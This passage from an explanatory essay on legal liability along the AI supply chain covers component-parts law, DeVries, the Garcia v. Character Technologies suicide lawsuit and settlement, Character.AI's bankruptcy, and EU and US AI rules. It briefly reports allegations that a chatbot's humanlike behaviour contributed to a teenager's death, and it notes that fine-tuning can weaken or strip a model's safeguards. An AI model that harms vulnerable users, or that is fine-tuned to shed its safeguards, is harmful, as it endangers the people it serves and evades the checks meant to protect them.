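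*Riegel* also let researchers study how manufacturers behave when they gain protection from liability. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (2020) found that after the ruling, approvals increased more in high-risk product categories than in low-risk ones. Manufacturers therefore respond to the liability they expect. The increase could mean that liability had kept useful treatments from patients, or that the protection let more dangerous devices through.

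### Whether the products became safer

Counts of patents and product launches cannot show which of those happened, because some inventions are meant to make products safer and others create new dangers. *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation* (2023) calls the first kind risk-mitigating technologies and gives the examples of child-resistant caps on medicine bottles and syringes with retractable needles. A rule that halved the number of inventions could still reduce injuries if it mostly stopped the dangerous ones.

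The implant study does not measure whether patients suffered fewer injuries after suppliers left. The physician study does not follow patients either, but it shows that caps reduced device patenting most where malpractice claims were common, as one would expect if the missing devices were safety devices. The radiation study identifies research aimed at reducing a particular risk, which is closer to measuring safety, but it does not count injuries avoided.

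In the 2024 litigation study, devices that firms introduced during and after litigation had fewer reported problems than earlier devices, and a smaller share of those problems were injuries or deaths. Firms also filed more patents whose titles or summaries mentioned safety or faults during litigation, but this increase ended when the lawsuits did.

Both measures have weaknesses. The researchers did not know how many people used each device, so fewer reports could simply mean fewer users. Doctors might also have kept a device with a bad reputation away from their sickest patients, which would make a new model look safer than it was. A patent that mentions faults may not lead to a product that prevents them. The evidence suggests litigation made devices safer, but it cannot show by how much, or whether the improvement was worth a delay of several years.

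### What carries over to AI developers

In the implant study, Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers might withdraw in the same way. The risk arises when a large supplier has many other customers, the small innovative firms it supplies may go bankrupt after an accident, and harms are hard to predict or to divide by contract. The clinic's software supplier could well be one of these small firms. If it went bankrupt after a series of missed allergies, patients would have a strong reason to sue the model's developer, and the developer might stop supplying its model for clinical software.

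But a developer can probably charge more for risk than DuPont could. In their model, the supplier leaves when the legal cost of a sale exceeds what any customer would pay. DuPont received five cents per implant. It was hard for DuPont to charge implant makers a higher price because it often sold through wholesalers and customers could resell the material. A developer that runs its model on its own servers knows which account is using it, and can charge a hospital more than a shop or require the hospital to carry insurance. A developer that releases a model for download is more like DuPont, because it may not know who is using the model or for what.

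The effect of liability on a developer's research also depends on how much of its revenue comes from the risky uses. Implants contributed almost nothing to DuPont's sales, so its polymer research did not change. If a developer earns much of its income from medicine, law and finance, liability in those fields will matter much more to it. As in Viscusi and Moore's data, the effect could go either way. Moderate liability would give the developer a reason to make its model more reliable, while very high liability could take away the profits that pay for the research. If the risky uses are a small part of its business, liability for them may do little for research, and the developer may find it cheaper to stop serving them.

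Leaving is also technically easier for a developer than it was for DuPont, which had to notify customers and wait about a year while they looked for other materials. A developer can switch off a topic, as Google did with some election summaries. Deployers might switch to another model faster than implant makers could find and test a new polymer. But if the alternative is a downloaded model from a company that courts can't easily reach, injured patients may be able to sue only a small deployer.

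The strongest reason to treat developers differently from DuPont is that developers can often prevent the harm. DuPont could not change the plastic in a patient's jaw, but a developer can correct a model that is already in use. In *Punishing Robots*, Galasso and Luo expect liability to shift toward producers who can see dangerous behaviour and redesign the product to prevent it. One of their examples is a company that runs a fleet of self-driving cars and can warn its passengers at once. They would keep some liability on users where a person still has to supervise the machine, because a surgeon who was not liable for a robot's mistakes might not train enough or prepare for a malfunction.

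The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act is a risky model for AI because it protects suppliers only if they stay out of the implant's design and testing. That condition suits a company that sells plastic, but an AI developer could lose a similar exemption by helping the clinic's supplier test its summaries or by building flags to guide the clinician's review. The developer's safest legal course would be to supply the model and learn as little as possible about how the clinic uses it. The exemption would make the developer less likely to abandon the clinic, but it would also discourage the joint precautions that could have caught the missing allergy.

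## Legal rules: how precaution is divided along a supply chain

The common-law rule that protected DuPont in the implant cases reflects a judgment, refined over many lawsuits, about who can best prevent a kind of harm. It is imperfect evidence of who that is, because judges and legislators also care about fairness and who can pay. But the people who made the rule had to decide real cases, usually without knowing what anyone's precautions cost.

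### The supplier of a sound component

The rule appears in section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a non-binding summary of American law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. Under it, a component supplier is liable for harm from the finished product if a defect in the component itself caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

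The Restatement's commentary calls it unjust and inefficient to hold a supplier liable merely because a buyer used a sound component badly. The supplier would have to learn enough about each buyer's product to check the work of the firm already responsible for it. A company that sells the same switch to 10,000 manufacturers would have to study 10,000 designs that the manufacturers have already studied.

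A supplier that helps with the integration already knows the buyer's design, so this reason for protecting it no longer applies. But ordinary cooperation does not make it liable. According to the commentary, technical advice about a component does not by itself count as substantial participation. In a 2006 case in Florida, a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, but the court found that it had not substantially participated in integrating them. The rule therefore leaves more room for joint precautions than the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act.

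The rule is harder to apply to a general model than to a switch, because a switch has a specification, while a general model is supposed to do almost anything. If the model drops allergies from summaries of every kind, the fault looks like a defect in the component, but it looks like bad integration if the model drops them only because the clinic's supplier fed it scanned notes, despite the developer's warning that the model could not read them reliably. Many real failures will fall between these two cases, and how they are classified may depend on the developer's documentation.

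### *DeVries* and the maker of the finished product

In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a manufacturer must warn users about a dangerous part that someone else adds to its product. Five companies had made pumps, turbines and other equipment for Navy ships. The equipment needed asbestos insulation or parts to work properly, but the companies often delivered it without asbestos, which the Navy added later. Two veterans developed cancer, and their families sued the companies for failing to warn the veterans.

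The lower court had allowed liability if the makers could foresee that someone would add asbestos. The makers argued that they owed nothing for parts they had not supplied. The Supreme Court chose a rule between these two, under which a maker must warn if its product requires the part, the maker knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger.

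The majority cited Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* and reasoned that the product maker knows what the finished product is, while a parts maker may know only that its part could end up in any number of products. Adding a warning also costs the product maker little, because it already has to warn about its own product. The majority rejected the broader foreseeability rule because makers would have to imagine every possible combination of their products with others, and users would receive too many warnings.

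Justice Gorsuch, dissenting with two colleagues, cited the same book and reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that a product's maker is generally the least-cost avoider of its risks, so the asbestos companies should have given the warning. He also argued that making other firms share that duty would weaken the asbestos companies' incentive to warn users properly. He wrote that someone who buys a butcher's knife expects a warning about knives but not about undercooked meat.

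The two opinions therefore disagree about whether the knowledge that matters is of the material or of the combination. The majority has the better argument on these facts, since using the equipment as intended could release the fibres. But Gorsuch also pointed out that the asbestos companies were bankrupt and the Navy probably immune, which left the equipment makers among the few defendants able to pay. A court in that position may be tempted to find that the firm able to pay could also have prevented the harm most cheaply. The majority limited its rule to maritime law, which has traditionally given sailors special protection.

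Under the majority's reasoning, the duty to warn about an AI tool would fall first on the deployer. The clinic's supplier sells a tool that cannot work without a model, and it knows that doctors will rely on the summaries. Even if the clinic rented the model separately, the supplier would be better placed than the developer to warn that a summary might omit an allergy.

### Sharkey's use of the cheapest-avoider test

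The legal scholar Catherine Sharkey instead compares the developer to the equipment maker. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she reads *DeVries* as a decision that the equipment maker was essentially the cheapest cost avoider. In her example, a company that makes an image generator learns that people are training it further on child sexual abuse material. The generator corresponds to the turbine and the abusive material to the asbestos. She suggests that the company may then have a duty to warn or to build safeguards.

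*DeVries* gives the policy only limited support, though the policy may still be right. The Navy's equipment required asbestos, whereas an image generator works well without abusive training material. The majority also expressly refused to impose a duty just because a maker could foresee what others might add. Sharkey's argument is stronger where the developer knows about the misuse and can stop it cheaply, as it often can if the further training happens on its own servers. A developer that has released the model for download may know about the misuse but be unable to prevent it.

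Sharkey also relies on a California Supreme Court decision recognising that a component supplier may be the firm best placed to make a product safe, or the only one an injured person can reach. A model's developer could therefore be liable for a defective component regardless of its terms of service. She adds that a manufacturer's duties continue after the sale, so a developer that tested its model before release still cannot ignore what users discover later.

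Sharkey's other main argument is that liability produces information regulators can use. When a regulator approves a drug, nobody yet knows how it will affect everyone who takes it. Lawsuits give the manufacturer a reason to keep looking for dangers, and the regulator can use the findings to set better rules. Sharkey expects liability to do the same for AI until legislators know enough to write good standards. This conflicts with Ramakrishnan's warning that liability discourages developers from investigating their models. Both effects are plausible, but the drug example depends on a regulator that already requires trials and safety reports, so it is weaker evidence of what liability alone would do.

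### Google and Character.AI

In *Garcia*, an American court applied the component-parts rule to a language model. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, where the founders had previously developed language models.

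In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, but the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the claim against Google continue. At this stage, a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim.

The court reasoned that Google had not supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. This suggests that a developer that shares safety research does not become a component supplier to everyone who copies its published methods. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the underlying model was first built at Google. The court accepted this as an adequate claim that Google had supplied a component.

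The court also found that Garcia had adequately alleged substantial participation by Google, which had supplied computing infrastructure and specialised chips. She said the app could not have existed without them. The alleged defect was that the model behaved too much like a person, which led her son to attach too much meaning to its words.

The computing allegation does little to show who could have prevented the harm, because a firm that rents out chips may be essential to a product and still have no influence over how the product's chatbots talk to children. Garcia's allegations about the model itself are much more relevant to identifying the cheapest avoider, because whoever designed the model could have made it less humanlike.

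The court allowed a separate claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and part of the alleged evidence of Google's knowledge was its own research into the dangers of its models. Ramakrishnan warns about this use of a company's own research.

Google disputed the ruling, and a spokesperson said the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*. No court resolved that dispute. In January 2026, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle the case along with four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, as ABC 17 News reported. The court dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google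 and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The terms were not immediately available, so it is unclear how the companies divided the cost. *Garcia* therefore shows that a plaintiff can get past the first stage against an alleged component supplier, but not that such a supplier is liable.

### When the deployer cannot pay

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company cited both potential liability from lawsuits and its high costs. The bankruptcy shows how little may be left for people with claims, but it is not evidence that liability alone can destroy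 an AI company, because the company also cited its high costs.

Character.AI owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. An investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million. Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that only $24.7 million of that bid was cash. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. If the court approves both sales, they will bring in about $44.7 million in cash, less than the company's debts, even before counting the costs of the bankruptcy and any new injury claims.

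Suppose $45 million is available to pay $55 million of existing debts and $45 million in new awards to injured users, all with equal priority. Each creditor would receive 45 cents on the dollar. If some lenders had priority over the other creditors, the injured users could receive much less.

A firm that could pay for a harm when it occurs may also be unable to pay when the claims arrive. In August 2024, six months after Setzer's death, Character Technologies announced a licensing deal with Google worth $2.7 billion, according to Garcia's complaint. Two years later the company was insolvent. A law that relies on deployers to compensate victims would have to require insurance or reserves from the start, because the money may have gone to investors or employees by the time victims sue.

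Bankruptcy can also leave old claims with one company while another gains the power to make the product safer. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. The platform is to keep operating under a new owner, who would have reason to avoid future harm but might owe nothing to people the chatbots had already injured.

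Character Technologies is an unusual deployer because it ran its own language model as well as the app. A small firm that rents a model may have even fewer assets to sell. Its victims would then have reason to sue the developer, just as Vitek's patients sued DuPont, but the component-parts rule would protect the developer if the model was sound. This protection is efficient if the developer could not have prevented the harm, but it leaves the victims without compensation.

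### How the European Union divides the duties

The EU's AI Act assigns precautions before anyone is hurt. "Deployer" has a narrower meaning in the Act than in the usual economic discussion. Under the Act, the clinic that uses the summary tool is a deployer, the supplier that built the tool is the "provider" of an AI system, and the developer is the provider of a general-purpose model.

The EU AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it and give firms that build on it the information they need, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also test them, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties fall on few firms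 and apply regardless of what their customers do.

The duties further down the chain depend on how the system is used. If a system is high-risk, as many medical and hiring systems are, its provider must manage the risks of that use, test the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation using it must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works. For a shop's chatbot, the rules usually require little more than telling customers they are talking to a machine. This resembles the cheapest arrangement in the break-even example, where every product has the shared safeguard and only high-stakes products add tailored precautions.

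The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Under the original Act, most duties on high-risk systems were to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for areas such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A long delay would mean that developers were regulated well before many deployers.

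A separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive, covers compensation. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive it replaces still covers older products. The new directive treats software as a product, including software that runs on the supplier's servers. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care. The maker of a defective component is also liable, even if it took reasonable care, if the component made the finished product defective and the manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. A general model inside a summary tool very probably counts as such a component, although courts have yet to confirm this.

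An injured patient could therefore claim the whole loss from either the supplier or the developer, and the firm that paid could then seek a contribution from the other under national law. This is close to the two-step arrangement Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the patient can still claim from the developer. But the patient still has to prove that the model was defective, although rules on evidence make this somewhat easier. A component maker can also escape liability by proving that the fault came from the finished product's design or its manufacturer's instructions, which again protects a firm that could not control the integration.

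The directive makes an exception for small software companies by allowing a manufacturer to agree by contract not to recover its losses from one that supplied a defective software component. The patient keeps every claim, but the manufacturer bears the cost even if the small company could have prevented the defect more cheaply. The exception helps small companies survive but weakens the incentive for prevention.

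### American state laws for large developers

California and New York regulate only the top of the supply chain. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, must report critical safety incidents, and may not punish employees who raise serious concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties on large developers and gives them only 72 hours to report an incident.

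Neither law requires the clinic's supplier to do anything, and neither compensates a patient. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An omitted allergy falls far below that threshold, even if the error recurs in thousands of clinics, because each omission is a separate incident.

For the dangers these laws cover, it makes sense to start with large developers. Few deployers can test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and a victim of a catastrophe might never collect damages. But the penalties are small. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of revenue for a firm that just meets the $500 million threshold. The laws probably rely less on the fear of fines than on publicity and on giving officials information they could use to write stricter rules.

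### The case for starting with developers

Large developers are few, well resourced and able to act once for many customers. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, consider them the sensible starting point for regulation for much the same reasons. They ask whether the law should also cover firms that modify a model, for example by training it further. They leave out firms that use a model unchanged, so their argument would apply to the clinic's supplier only if the supplier altered the model.

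One argument for placing legal duties directly on firms that modify models is that modification can easily undo the developer's precautions. Williams and colleagues cite research in which further training on ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. They also cite a study of methods for improving finished models, most of which raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If only the developer has legal duties, a regulator cannot act directly against a firm whose changes made the model dangerous. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do training that the law forbids the developer to do.

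The main objection is the number of firms the duty would cover. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. If 18,000 organisations each had to write a safety report costing $20,000 (an invented figure), the total would be $360 million, and a regulator would have 18,000 reports to read. The cost would be hardest on small firms, and some might leave the market or ignore the rule. Many would also lack the access needed to find out how their changes had affected the model. Limiting the duty to the riskiest 2% would cut the cost to $7.2 million, but someone would have to identify those firms.

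Putting every duty on the developer has drawbacks too. A developer that is responsible for its customers' changes may forbid useful ones, or monitor customers by storing their conversations for long periods. The developer also cannot predict every change, and it cannot control most changes once it has released a model for download.

Williams and colleagues therefore recommend voluntary guidance for both groups and legal duties for developers to anticipate risky modifications. Regulators would watch for harm from modified models and add duties for other firms if these measures failed. Williams and colleagues sketch duties that would apply only to a firm that modified an already regulated model and either knowingly and significantly weakened its safeguards or had other reason to think the change created unacceptable risk. The firm would have to register and show either that the risk remained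 acceptable or that it had added adequate protection.

This order also makes it less likely that a weak rule for deployers will lead developers to do less, since developers would already have their own duties. But there is still little evidence for acting against modifiers. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that confirmed cases of harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce, perhaps because journalists and investigators rarely establish whether anyone had modified the model.

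Their test, based on what a firm knew and did, looks better than one based on computation alone. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a firm that modifies a general model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. This threshold exempts nearly all small firms, but it would normally also exempt a firm that removes a model's safeguards using 1% of the original training computation.

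### Scale, context and new safety technology

The rules differ in whether they follow the developer's advantage of scale or the deployer's knowledge of context, and in how much they reward better technology:

| Rule | Follows scale | Follows context | Rewards new safety technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component-parts rule | Partly: a defective component brings liability in every product | Strongly | Only if it cures a defect in the component |
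| *DeVries* | Little | Strongly | Little, since a warning is enough |
| AI Act, general models | Strongly | Little, beyond sharing information | Somewhat, for systemic risks |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Little | Strongly | Somewhat, if it makes compliance cheaper |
| Product Liability Directive | Strongly for component defects | Partly | Yes, for dangers that someone could discover |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Strongly | Little | Little directly |

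The component-parts rule divides everyday harms sensibly between the two firms. It makes the developer responsible for model faults that appear in every product, and the deployer responsible for faults in its own product's design. The rule's weakness is the word "defective", because a model that leaves out allergies may not count as defective if it is as good as current technology allows.

American courts usually judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its benefits, and plaintiffs often point to a safer alternative. When safety technology gets cheaper, firms that have not adopted it therefore face more pressure to do so. Anthropic has made screening for weapons requests so cheap that a rival would find it harder to argue that it cannot afford to screen. But this pressure gives firms much more reason to adopt safety technology than to invent it. The firm that pays for the research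 gains little from its rivals' new obligations unless it can sell them the method.

The EU directive gives developers more reason to keep improving a product after release. A manufacturer that still controls its software cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after release if an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, caused it. This gives a developer that runs its model on its own servers a reason to look for cheap repairs.

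The directive also lets manufacturers avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can limit this defence. A developer's own ignorance is no excuse if the knowledge existed elsewhere. Outside scientists can often supply that knowledge for a switch or a drug, but the developer of a private AI model may be the only one able to do the research, and could help keep a danger undiscoverable by not doing it. Requiring developers to test their models and give outside experts access would make the defence harder to abuse.
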